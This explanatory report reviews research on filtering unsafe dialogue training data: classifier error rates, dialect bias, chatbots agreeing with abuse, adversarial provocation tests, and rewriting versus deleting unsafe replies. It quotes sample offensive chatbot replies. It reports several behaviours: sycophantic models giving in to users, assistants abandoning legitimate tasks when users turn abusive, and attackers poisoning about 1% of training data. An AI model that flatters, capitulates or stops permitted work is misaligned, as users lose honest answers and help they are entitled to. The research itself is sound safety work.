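Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used a word list to measure how misses fall and false alarms rise as a filter gets stricter. Most of their test sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to object to it. The rest were hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults. In English, the full list flagged 70.2% of the harmless sentences and missed 45.7% of the hateful ones. Removing very common words from the list reduced false alarms to 52.7% but raised misses to 60.7%.

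The same cut-off can also start flagging different text without warning. Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without publishing version numbers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, when researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

### A million pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 pairs, of which 5% are unsafe. The classifier catches 80% of the unsafe pairs and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

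| | Unsafe pairs | Harmless pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 40,000 | 95,000 | 135,000 |
| Kept | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |

Seven out of ten deleted pairs were harmless, even though the classifier correctly labeled about 90% of the harmless pairs. Harmless pairs outnumbered unsafe ones 19 to 1, so mislabeling about 10% of them was enough to delete more harmless pairs than unsafe ones. The filter still reduced the unsafe share of the data from 5% to about 1.2%.

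When less of the data is unsafe, a larger share of the deletions are mistakes. If only 1% of the pairs are unsafe, the same classifier removes 8,000 unsafe pairs and 99,000 harmless ones. Published tests often don't show this effect because they contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

### Error rates on conversations

Cheruvu and colleagues tested their refusal-based classifier, Perspective, and OpenAI's moderation tool on 12,000 pairs with offensive replies and 12,000 harmless pairs. The last two columns below apply the measured error rates to the million pairs in the example above.

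| Tool | Unsafe pairs caught | Harmless pairs flagged | Harmless pairs lost, per million | Unsafe pairs left, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion parameters | 85.8% | 2.05% | 19,500 | 7,100 |
| OpenAI moderation | 55.3% | 0.48% | 4,600 | 22,400 |
| Perspective | 52.1% | 0.39% | 3,700 | 23,900 |

The commercial tools rarely raised false alarms but missed nearly half of the offensive pairs. Part of this difference comes from each tool's cut-off. Cheruvu and colleagues used 0.5 for Perspective, and a lower cut-off would have caught more. The version of OpenAI's tool they tested is also older than the current one.

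All three false-alarm rates are probably lower than they would be on most real data, because every harmless pair came from Persona-Chat's polite conversations. Reddit users swear, argue and joke, which gives a classifier many more chances to flag harmless text by mistake.

The refusal-based classifier's performance also depends on how its prompt is worded. Across ten wordings of the question, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat caught an average of 73% of offensive pairs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. This largest model did worse than the two smaller ones. With that much variation, a developer who tried only one wording could get a very misleading result.

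An average can also hide a type of harm that a tool often misses. OpenAI's tool caught 70% of test replies that agreed with a toxic remark, but only 37% of those that ignored a sign that the other speaker might be at risk. For Perspective, the figures were 84% and 20%. Replies that ignore such a sign are often unsafe only in context. Other training examples look harmless even in context but still make a model trained on them less safe, so a better toxicity classifier would not find them.

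Newer guard models can do well on some tests. In *TRACE* (2026), a set of safety tests for reasoning models, the guard model PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. At these rates, a filter run on the million pairs would leave 4,800 unsafe pairs and delete 86,500 harmless ones. But when Sabadin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard on their more difficult English sentences, it flagged 61% of the harmless ones and missed less than 1% of the hateful ones. A model's error rate on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another, and developers need to check a sample of their own pairs by hand.

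Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each tool ranks the sentences, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5. In English, a conventional toxicity classifier reached 0.52, the 8-billion-parameter version of the guard model Qwen3Guard reached 0.84, and PolyGuard reached 0.87. Individual native speakers labelled the same sentences with 99% accuracy, averaged over the hateful and harmless groups. The comparison slightly favours people, because the English test contains only sentences on which most of them agreed. All three researchers are connected with a company that sells an alternative to judging messages by their vocabulary, so they have a commercial interest in the result, although they did not test the company's products.

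The smallest version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of the sentences that object to hate speech while quoting or referring to it. Such false alarms matter especially for dialogue models. A good reply to an insult often repeats part of it, so a filter like this would delete many of the replies that could teach a model how to respond.

Some false alarms come from how a filter defines harm, rather than from a mistake in applying the definition. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three tools on 258 conversations between therapists and clients. OpenAI's tool flagged 2% of the material and ShieldGemma 1%, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of what Llama Guard flagged was in its specialised advice category, which covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Without that category, its rate would have been about 3%, close to the others. A developer who used Llama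 Guard to clean data for a counselling chatbot would delete many of the replies the chatbot was supposed to learn.

### Filters that disagree

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 web pages each. The filters were the two word lists, three classifiers (Perspective, Profanity Check and one built with FastText) and two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had recommended.

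Of the three classifiers, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, Profanity Check flagged 2,155 and FastText flagged 2,649. Profanity Check caught 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and FastText caught 77% of them. But Profanity Check caught only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so a developer who switched between these two would remove mostly different text.

The quality filters did not remove much harmful text. The filter based on Reddit recommendations kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a word list or classifier had flagged as harmful. If 1% of the sentences were harmful before filtering, about 1.3% would be afterwards. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the harmful ones. These filters were used on web pages, but the result supports the suggestion from the dialogue experiments that filtering for quality can make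 the data slightly more harmful.

The researchers also examined which people the deleted sentences mentioned. They identified about 128,000 mentions of named people per sample and grouped them by gender and by whether the person came from a Western or a formerly colonised country. With every word list and classifier, one of the groups of women lost the most mentions. The word list that Google's researchers used to clean C4, a large collection of web text, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. FastText removed 0.9% and 0.3%, and Perspective removed 0.13% and 0.11%, a negligible difference.

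Some of these deletions were probably intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women in the deleted sentences was pornographic actor. The figures describe the people mentioned in a text, who are usually not its authors, so they cannot show whose way of speaking the filters remove.

### Whose language the filters remove

Research on that question began with African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this variety. Sabadin and colleagues recount that part of the problem came from the people who labelled the training data. These labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in.

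In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. All the methods that changed the model's predictions raised perplexity more on African American English, and on tweets that mention minority identities, than on English associated with white speakers. One of these methods, which steers the model as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with words like "gay" or "Muslim". Crowdworkers also found that the altered models were more likely to go off topic when a prompt was in African American English.

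Only one of these methods, further training on comments labelled non-toxic, resembles data filtering. The experiment shows that biased labels can harm a model, but it does not measure how much harm a filter would do, because the researchers did not train a new model on data with pairs removed.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared C4 with a version that had not been filtered with its word list. The list had removed 37% of the documents that a program identified as African American English, reducing them from 447,032 to 280,604, but only about 8% of all documents. They also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans.

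The 37% is a rough figure, because native speakers who read a sample of the documents found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rap artists. Some deletions were justified, since the word list removed texts that the readers thought a model shouldn't imitate. The loss may be smaller for conversational data, because most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real speech than tweets or song lyrics. Collections from social media would be likely to lose more.

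Current language models still have trouble with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the eight systems reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on words reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and hostile use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, so a better-written policy may not solve the problem.

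Dialect can also make a tool miss harm. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on prompts in five dialects of English. One filter flagged too many harmless prompts, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed harmful ones. Gaps between languages can be even larger. On Sabadin and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful sentences in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. The word list flagged none of the Hindi sentences, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries were in a different script from the test sentences. Comparing false alarms alone would therefore wrongly suggest that it treated Hindi speakers best.

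### How strict should a filter be?

The argument for strict filtering is that keeping an unsafe pair can hurt a model more than losing a harmless one. Cheruvu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attackers made a chatbot toxic by planting bad pairs in as little as 1% of its training data. After filtering, the data in the worked example is still 1.2% unsafe, though ordinary unsafe pairs may do less damage than ones an attacker has chosen. Harmless pairs are also plentiful. When Xu, Ju and colleagues deleted 70% of their Reddit data, a model trained on the rest scored about as well on polite conversation as one trained on all of it.

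A developer can express this preference as a cut-off. Suppose that keeping an unsafe pair is k times as bad as deleting a harmless one, and that a given pair has probability p of being unsafe. Keeping it has an expected cost of kp and deleting it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the developer should delete it when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If k is 19, the developer should delete every pair with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe, and accept that many deletions will be mistakes.

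This rule requires scores that are true probabilities, and most classifiers' scores are not. Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose a score of 0.5 means that a pair in such a dataset is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In data where only 5% of pairs are unsafe, the same score means the odds that a pair is unsafe are 1 to 19, or a 5% chance. A cut-off of 0.5 would then be right only for a developer who thinks keeping an unsafe pair is 19 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

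The main objection to strict filtering is that it treats all harmless pairs as equally valuable. Deleting a thousand ordinary chats does little harm to a model that has seen millions of them, but a thousand conversations in a dialect that makes up a tenth of a percent of the data are much harder to replace. Xu, Pathak and colleagues argue that speakers of such a dialect would have to change how they write for the model to understand them. They also point to Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

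None of these studies trained dialogue models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data and then had speakers of the affected dialects talk to them. The evidence that filters remove more of some people's language is strong, but the size of the effect on conversation is unknown. Standard tests on polite crowdsourced conversations would probably not reveal it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a developer who grades the model with the same classifier that filtered its data will not see the problem either, because the classifier's errors also affect the grades.

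The loss probably matters more in the context than in the reply. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, but such a chatbot still has to understand what they write. A filter that checks only the reply would keep more of those contexts than one that deletes a pair when it flags either side.

Loosening the filter for a dialect would leave more of the abuse aimed at its speakers in the data, so developers need to measure both kinds of error for each dialect or language. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 test cases per dialect give an 80% chance of detecting a dialect where the rate is 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% would take about 800 test cases per dialect.

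## Why can a model trained on clean conversations still fail with a hostile user?

Suppose a filter made no mistakes and removed every pair with an abusive context or reply. A model trained on the rest could still respond badly to an insult, because it would never have seen anyone answer one. Xu and colleagues raised this problem in the 2020 paper that tested the pair filter, and concluded that cleaning the data cannot be enough for a chatbot that has to answer offensive messages.

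### No examples of how to answer abuse

If no training pair has an abusive context, training doesn't directly reward or penalise what the model writes after abuse. Two models could fit the filtered data equally well, even if one answers an insult calmly and the other insults the user back. How each model responds to abuse depends on what it learned from other contexts.

Besides copying from the context, models tend to agree rather than contradict, a habit they learned in training. Agreeing is usually fine in a friendly conversation, such as answering "me too" to someone who loves hiking, but agreeing with a cruel remark endorses it. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a person says that they make fun of old people, who are "gross". BlenderBot answers "Old people are gross, I agree", and DialoGPT answers "They are gross."

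Chatbots meet hostile users fairly often. Xu and colleagues cite a study that found almost 30 times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) estimate in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of 1.5 million messages, for example by insulting it, threatening it or pressuring it to ignore its rules. Most of the messages were sent in 2023 to a website where people compare chatbots. Many visitors were deliberately testing the models, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

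Real filters would not remove all these messages. Zeng and colleagues' figures imply that the harassment and hate categories of OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only about one in six of them. A filter built on those categories would leave the rest in the data as contexts, along with the replies that followed. That could help a model if the replies were good, but on Reddit they often aren't.

### Agreeing with an offensive remark

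A reply can be offensive because it insults a person or group, or only because it agrees with an offensive remark. Baheti, Sap and colleagues studied both kinds in *Just Say No* (2021), using ToxiChat, a collection of 2,000 Reddit threads. They chose half of the threads at random and half because a classifier had predicted that the last comment was offensive. They then had DialoGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, each generate a reply to every thread.

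Five crowdworkers read each thread and marked which comments and replies were offensive, and whether each one agreed or disagreed with the comments before it. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it. Of the human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of replies to safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, so the replies come disproportionately from those who share its view. A dialogue model learns from the recorded replies, and its training data doesn't include the reactions of readers who said nothing. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

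The crowdworkers often disagreed about who was agreeing with whom, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.22 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the combined labels closely matched those of a careful annotator on 40 threads, and an automatic classifier found a similar pattern in 5 million other threads.

### What DialoGPT's filter changed

The filter on DialoGPT's training data could not detect agreement with a hostile message because Zhang and colleagues applied their phrase list only to the reply. They also left out whole forums, which must have removed some hostile messages, but any that remained could still be followed by "I agree".

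The crowdworkers judged 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies offensive, and 389 of GPT-3's. Profanity appeared in 6 of DialoGPT's offensive replies (3.35%) and 154 of GPT-3's (39.59%), compared with 66.47% of the offensive replies by Reddit users. Baheti and colleagues attribute DialoGPT's low share to the filter, which is plausible because a phrase list is well suited to finding swear words. Excluding the profane replies narrows the gap between the models to 173 offensive replies against 235.

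Even that gap may have little to do with the filter. GPT-3 is about 500 times as large as the version of DialoGPT in this test and was trained on different data. A quarter of DialoGPT's replies also made no sense in context, compared with an eighth of GPT-3's, and a reply that makes no sense is less likely to offend. Zhang and colleagues knew that their filter had not solved the problem, and when they published DialoGPT, they withheld the code for generating replies because the model was occasionally toxic.

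Baheti and colleagues then tested a stricter selection by fine-tuning DialoGPT only on Reddit replies that their own classifier had labelled safe. When the model answered 500 offensive comments, the share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but the share that agreed with the comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Agreement fell only when they selected replies that were both safe and neutral towards the previous comment, which produced 18.2% offensive replies and 9.0% that agreed. These figures come from automatic classifiers, and the one for agreement was not very accurate. The rise in agreement, from 69 replies to 92, is also only just larger than chance would explain.

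Human annotators compared some of the models on 250 offensive threads. BlenderBot, which had been fine-tuned on polite conversations, gave the fewest offensive replies, 13.6% against DialoGPT's 26.0%. Yet it agreed with the offensive comment most often, in 26.0% of cases against 21.2%. Many of its replies were friendly and sympathetic, and began with phrases like "I know, right?" The difference is only 12 replies and could be due to chance, but BlenderBot's politeness did not make it much less likely to agree with offensive comments.

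Agreement is not always harmful. BlenderBot responded to a tirade about a basketball player by mildly saying that it didn't like him either, and the annotators found nothing offensive in the reply.

### When only the context makes a reply unsafe

Agreement is one of several ways in which an innocent-looking reply can do harm. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, describe six:

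| Category | Context | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | "You are totally a troll." | "Aren't you?" |
| Ignoring a risk | A user asks whether suicide is the only way out | The chatbot calls it a good option |
| Unauthorised expertise | "Can pneumonia cause blood in urine?" | A confident medical explanation |
| Agreeing with toxicity | A user applauds someone for using violence | "I agree, I would like to see this happen." |
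| Biased opinion | A user will be flying over Cape Verde | "I bet the people there are pretty lazy." |
| Continuing a sensitive topic | "How do you like Trump?" | "I don't like him at all." |

They collected 11,492 safe and unsafe pairs for the first five categories and left out the sixth as too subjective. Every reply had to be acceptable when read alone. They then trained classifiers to recognise the unsafe pairs and sort them by category, once with the context and once without it. F1, which balances the share of a classifier's labels that are correct against the share of true cases it finds, was 84.0 out of 100 with the context and 70.6 without. The context mattered most for replies that offend the user (85.2 against 63.0) and least for medical advice (94.5 against 90.9), which can usually be identified from the reply's vocabulary.

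Existing tools did far worse. Given only the reply, Perspective caught 6.3% of the unsafe pairs and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, caught 5.3%. Sun and colleagues made this outcome likely by using Detoxify to discard openly toxic replies when they built the dataset. The result shows that these tools miss this kind of harm, but not how common the harm is in ordinary data.

Giving Perspective the context and the reply as a single text raised the share of unsafe pairs it caught to 62.3%, but it then flagged 45% of the safe pairs too. A tool used this way can flag a pair because of toxic words in the context, regardless of whether the reply supports or rejects them.

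Simple filters fail in different ways. When the user applauds violence, a filter that scores only the reply keeps "I agree". A filter that deletes a pair when either side is toxic may remove that pair, but it would then also remove one in which the reply condemned the violence. The pneumonia pair would probably pass both filters, since neither side is toxic. To keep the good answers and remove the bad ones, a filter has to evaluate how the reply relates to its context.

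A flag rate based on replies alone has the same weakness, so it can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Sun and colleagues therefore checked chatbots' replies twice, first alone and then with the context. Averaged over the kinds of harm they measured, 14–15% of replies from three sizes of BlenderBot were unsafe, compared with 24–29% for three sizes of DialoGPT. But when the context was toxic, the BlenderBot models agreed with it in 26–45% of replies and the DialoGPT models in 17–36%. Baheti and colleagues, using different contexts and a different classifier, also found that the politer chatbot was safer overall but no less likely to agree with abuse.

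### Provoking chatbots on purpose

Xu and colleagues designed the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue test to measure how chatbots respond to people who want them to misbehave. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with a chatbot, trying to draw out unsafe replies while still chatting naturally. After each reply, they estimated what share of the population would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half, or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels.

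At first, many of the crowdworkers swore at the chatbot. Xu and colleagues then changed the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects. After that, the crowdworkers wrote fewer unsafe messages but got more unsafe replies. A filter or classifier that looks for abusive contexts could miss many of the messages that led to those replies. The crowdworkers also got unsafe replies more often later in a conversation, probably because they had worked out that chatbot's weaknesses.

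For the final test, the researchers took 180 of these conversations, from sessions with several models, and had each chatbot write the next reply. Three people judged each reply. The table shows the results for models without added safety measures.

| Model | Acceptable replies | Replies most people would consider unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.4% | 16.7% |
| BlenderBot before polite fine-tuning | 57.2% | 15.0% |
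| BlenderBot | 55.0% | 12.2% |
| DialoGPT | 52.8% | 22.8% |
| DialoGPT, at least 20 tokens per reply | 61.7% | 16.7% |

The two BlenderBot rows are the most informative because they show the same network before and after training on polite conversations. The training halved its flag rate in ordinary Reddit contexts. Under provocation, however, the trained network gave 99 acceptable replies out of 180, compared with 103 before training, so the improvement disappeared.

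A smaller model that could write in a chosen style had a similar problem. In ordinary Reddit contexts, choosing a calm style cut its flag rate from 16.1% to 3.8%. But on the adversarial test, 60.0% of its calm replies were acceptable, compared with 62.2% when no style was set. A developer who tested either model only in ordinary conversations would have greatly overestimated its safety.

The results for DialoGPT are weak evidence about its filter, because DialoGPT and BlenderBot also differ in their training data, fine-tuning and reply length. Length alone seems to matter a good deal, since DialoGPT's score rose by nine points when it had to write longer replies. With only 180 replies per model, most of the differences in the middle column could also be due to chance.

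None of these models was trained on data with every abusive context removed. The test shows that polite fine-tuning does not protect a chatbot from provocation. But it did not include the models pretrained on filtered Reddit data, so it can't show whether deleting abusive contexts makes a chatbot more vulnerable. The argument for keeping some abusive contexts is plausible, but it relies on reasoning and related models rather than a direct experiment.

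### How current assistants handle hostility

BlenderBot and DialoGPT are early chatbots. Today's assistants, which are far larger and trained to refuse harmful requests, have different problems with hostile users.

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight assistants in July 2026. A simulated user asked for help with a harmless task, such as coding or planning, and became more abusive over five messages. Each assistant went through 48 such conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. The table shows how each assistant replied to the last message. An assistant "left for good" if it said it would not continue and offered no way to resume. It "stepped back" if it withdrew in a less final way, such as by pausing.

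| Assistant | Left for good | Stepped back | Offered further help | Did some of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 31% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 50% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 100% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 100% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 100% | 92% |
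| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 83% | 79% |

Most of these assistants stopped working on a legitimate request, though some were still willing to return to it. Whether this is a failure depends on what you want from an assistant. A company might think it reasonable to end an abusive conversation, but a user who has lost their temper over a bug still needs the bug fixed. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 kept working, and each objected to the user's tone in 75% of its replies.

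Human coders agreed fairly well with the automatic labels about which assistants had left for good, but less well about which had stepped back, so the second column is less reliable. Guey and colleagues did not measure whether the assistants insulted the user in return. They also could not tell whether the behaviour came from training data, hidden instructions or separate safety systems, so their results don't show what filtering contributed.

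A current model can still write insults when they fit the conversation. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) fed ChatGPT 4.0 the transcripts of five real arguments about parking, one turn at a time. They scored each reply by its insulting words and phrases, its length, and whether it addressed the other person directly. ChatGPT became more hostile as the arguments went on, although it stayed less impolite than the people had been and often used sarcasm instead of open insults. Desmarais (2026) reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* that the researchers had asked for the most plausible response. In a shouting match, that may well be an insult, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model can write than of how it treats a rude user.

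Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has proved more persistent. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-4o mini agreed with users' opinions much less than ChatGPT-3.5 and stayed neutral more often. But *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) shows that models often hold back criticism when they speak to the person concerned. A model may judge someone's behaviour wrong when asked for an independent verdict, but not say so when that person is the user.

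Longer conversations can make this worse. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), five models gave in to users on medical questions in 6.99% of multi-turn trials, compared with 2.53% of single-turn ones. One of the five, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both.

Filtering out replies that visibly give in to the user might not stop a model from learning to give in. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that learned to abandon correct answers under pressure, even though their training data contained no overt examples of this. A toxicity check wouldn't reliably find the resulting harmful replies either. *BenSyc* (2026) tested 15 models on Bengali social media conversations and found that replies that escalated a conflict were often fluent and sounded emotionally supportive.

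## Is it better to delete an unsafe pair or to rewrite its reply?

A developer can keep the context of an abusive pair and replace only the reply, instead of deleting the whole pair. The model still trains on hostile messages, but each comes with a reply worth imitating. Xu and colleagues call this "baking in" safety and use the exchange below to show the difference.

| Version | Context | Reply the model learns |
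|---|---|---|
| Original | "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" | "I accept that I hate you too." |
| Deleted | – | – |
| Rewritten | "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" | "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", then a suggestion to discuss Party City, a chain of shops |

Deleting the pair leaves the model with no example of how to answer this message. Training on a rewritten reply makes that reply more likely and other replies, including the insult, less likely. In most experiments that compare the two methods, rewriting makes models safer than deletion does, sometimes by a wide margin. But rewriting costs more and can make a model evasive.

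### Teaching a model to change the subject

Xu and colleagues replaced a reply whenever a safety classifier flagged it or the message just before it. The replacement was a non-sequitur, a stock reply that changes the subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 harmless ones. The developer needs the classifier only while preparing the data. This is useful for a model that other people can download, because they could switch off a separate filter.

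The researchers first trained a 400-million-parameter model from scratch on Reddit data prepared this way. They rewrote only half of the flagged pairs and deleted the rest, to keep the model from training too much on non-sequiturs. Their pair filter had flagged 30% of this data, so non-sequiturs probably made up about 18% of the remaining pairs (15 of every 85). In the table, the flag rate was measured on Reddit contexts and F1 on the polite conversations of ConvAI2.

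| Flagged Reddit pairs | Fine-tuning | Flag rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | none | 15.9% | 0.153 |
| Deleted | none | 5.8% | 0.154 |
| Rewritten | none | 0.05% | 0.072 |
| Deleted | polite conversations | 6.8% | 0.185 |
| Rewritten | polite conversations | 13.2% | 0.187 |
| Rewritten | polite conversations and non-sequiturs | 6.1% | 0.187 |
| Rewritten | same, with three times the weight on non-sequiturs | 0.2% | 0.186 |

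A flag rate of 0.05% is one reply in 2,000. But the model changed the subject so often, even in polite conversation, that its F1 fell by half. Fine-tuning on polite conversations restored F1 but raised the flag rate to 13.2%, twice that of the model trained with deletion. Polite conversations contain no non-sequiturs, so the model probably stopped changing the subject without learning another way to answer abuse. That does not explain why it did worse than a model that had never learned to change the subject, and Xu and colleagues offer no explanation.

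Mixing non-sequiturs into the fine-tuning data as well solved the problem. With the heavier weight, the flag rate was 0.2%, compared with 6.8% for deletion, and F1 was about the same.

F1 on polite conversations doesn't measure how evasive the model became on Reddit. The researchers measured that evasiveness for the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, which they fine-tuned further on a mixture of its usual conversations and rewritten pairs.

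| Weight of rewritten pairs | Non-sequiturs among replies to Reddit contexts | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot) | – | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.0 | 49.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 66.1% | 0.9% |

The safest version changed the subject in two-thirds of its replies, although the classifier flags only 16.5% of human replies on Reddit. Much of the improvement therefore came from not answering. Its other replies were safer too, since even if they included every reply the classifier flagged, their flag rate would be 2.7%, well below BlenderBot's 10.0%. But the model may have changed the subject in the contexts most likely to draw out something offensive.

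This version produced almost no non-sequiturs in ordinary conversations. Raters preferred it to BlenderBot as a long-term conversation partner in 46% of comparisons, close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. A version trained to give a stock apology instead won only 40%, a statistically significant loss. Unlike a non-sequitur, an apology ends the subject without giving the other person something else to talk about.

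When crowdworkers tried to provoke the models, the one trained on rewritten replies responded acceptably 75.6% of the time, compared with 55.0% for BlenderBot. BlenderBot reached 87.2% when a comparable classifier ran alongside it and a non-sequitur was substituted whenever the classifier flagged a message. The trained model had therefore learned only part of what the classifier could detect. Xu and colleagues did not run this test on their models trained with deletion, so it shows that rewriting helps against provocation, but not how much better it works than deletion.

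### Writing a reply to fit the context

Cheruvu and colleagues mixed toxic pairs into a set of conversations, then compared deletion and rewriting on that same set. Their method, Optimus, uses a classifier to flag suspicious pairs, followed by three more steps.

The first step replaces each flagged reply with either the stock apology that Xu and colleagues used or a contextual reply written by the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. For a contextual reply, the program gives the model the context without the toxic reply and prompts it for an empathetic, prosocial answer. In the paper's example, a user proposes legalising hate crimes, and the new reply is a refusal followed by "Let's focus on inclusivity and respect."

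In the second step, the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the whole dataset with the replacements in place. The dataset still contains the toxic pairs that the classifier missed, and they have the same weight in training as any other pair.

The third step tries to counteract them with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Developers usually ask people which reply they prefer. Optimus needs no such judgements, because it treats every replacement as better than the toxic reply it replaced. For a context x, a replacement h and a toxic reply t, training maximises the average of

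log σ( β log [π(h | x) ÷ π₀(h | x)] − β log [π(t | x) ÷ π₀(t | x)] )

Here π is the chatbot in training and π₀ is a copy of it frozen at the end of the second step. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The objective rewards the chatbot for making the replacement more probable than it was in the frozen copy, and the toxic reply less probable.

At the start, the chatbot and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of the replacement and halves that of the toxic reply. With β = 0.3, the researchers' usual setting, the number in the outer brackets becomes 0.3 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.42, and σ rises to 0.60. If the replacement instead becomes ten times as likely and the toxic reply a tenth as likely, σ reaches 0.80.

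The push on each pair is proportional to 1 − σ, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over this example. Shen and colleagues' training against removed pairs had no built-in mechanism to weaken the push in this way. A smaller β lets the chatbot move further from its copy. In one series of runs, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the flag rate from 10.9% to 7.5% and raised perplexity slightly, from 5.86 to 6.05.

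### Deletion and replacement on the same data

The table gives flag rates in toxic contexts for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the hardest model to protect. With offensive pairs, its flag rate was 8.8% after training on clean data and 50.8% with no filter. With the subtler pairs, such as replies that agree with a toxic remark, the rates were 13.1% and 59.6%.

| Toxic pairs | Classifier | Deleted | Stock reply | Contextual reply | Stock reply, then preferences | Contextual reply, then preferences |
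|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Llama 2 | 28.2% | 0.9% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Offensive | OpenAI | 38.0% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 2.8% | 15.4% |
| Offensive | Perspective | 29.0% | 1.9% | 14.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Subtler | Llama 2 | 44.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Subtler | OpenAI | 53.0% | 14.4% | 19.5% | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| Subtler | Perspective | 51.7% | 13.7% | 16.9% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

Replacing unsafe replies worked better than deleting the pairs in every comparison. For the two smaller models, BlenderBot and BART, replacement alone lowered the flag rate to between 0 and 6.4%. On the subtler pairs, for example, BART's rate was 52.1% when the researchers deleted the pairs that the Llama 2 classifier flagged, and 0% when they replaced the replies instead.

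Many of these rates are lower than those of models trained on clean data. A perfect filter would leave only clean data, so replacement did better here than perfect deletion could have. This is the best evidence that a model needs to see hostile messages together with good replies.

The size of the effect is less certain. The test contexts came from the same collections as the rewritten ones, so the models may have learned to recognise that kind of message more than hostility in general. A model that gives the stock apology in every toxic context would never be flagged, and Cheruvu and colleagues do not report how often their models did this. They also included contextual replacements in the training data for the classifier that measured the results, presumably as safe examples, which could make it less likely to flag replies in that style.

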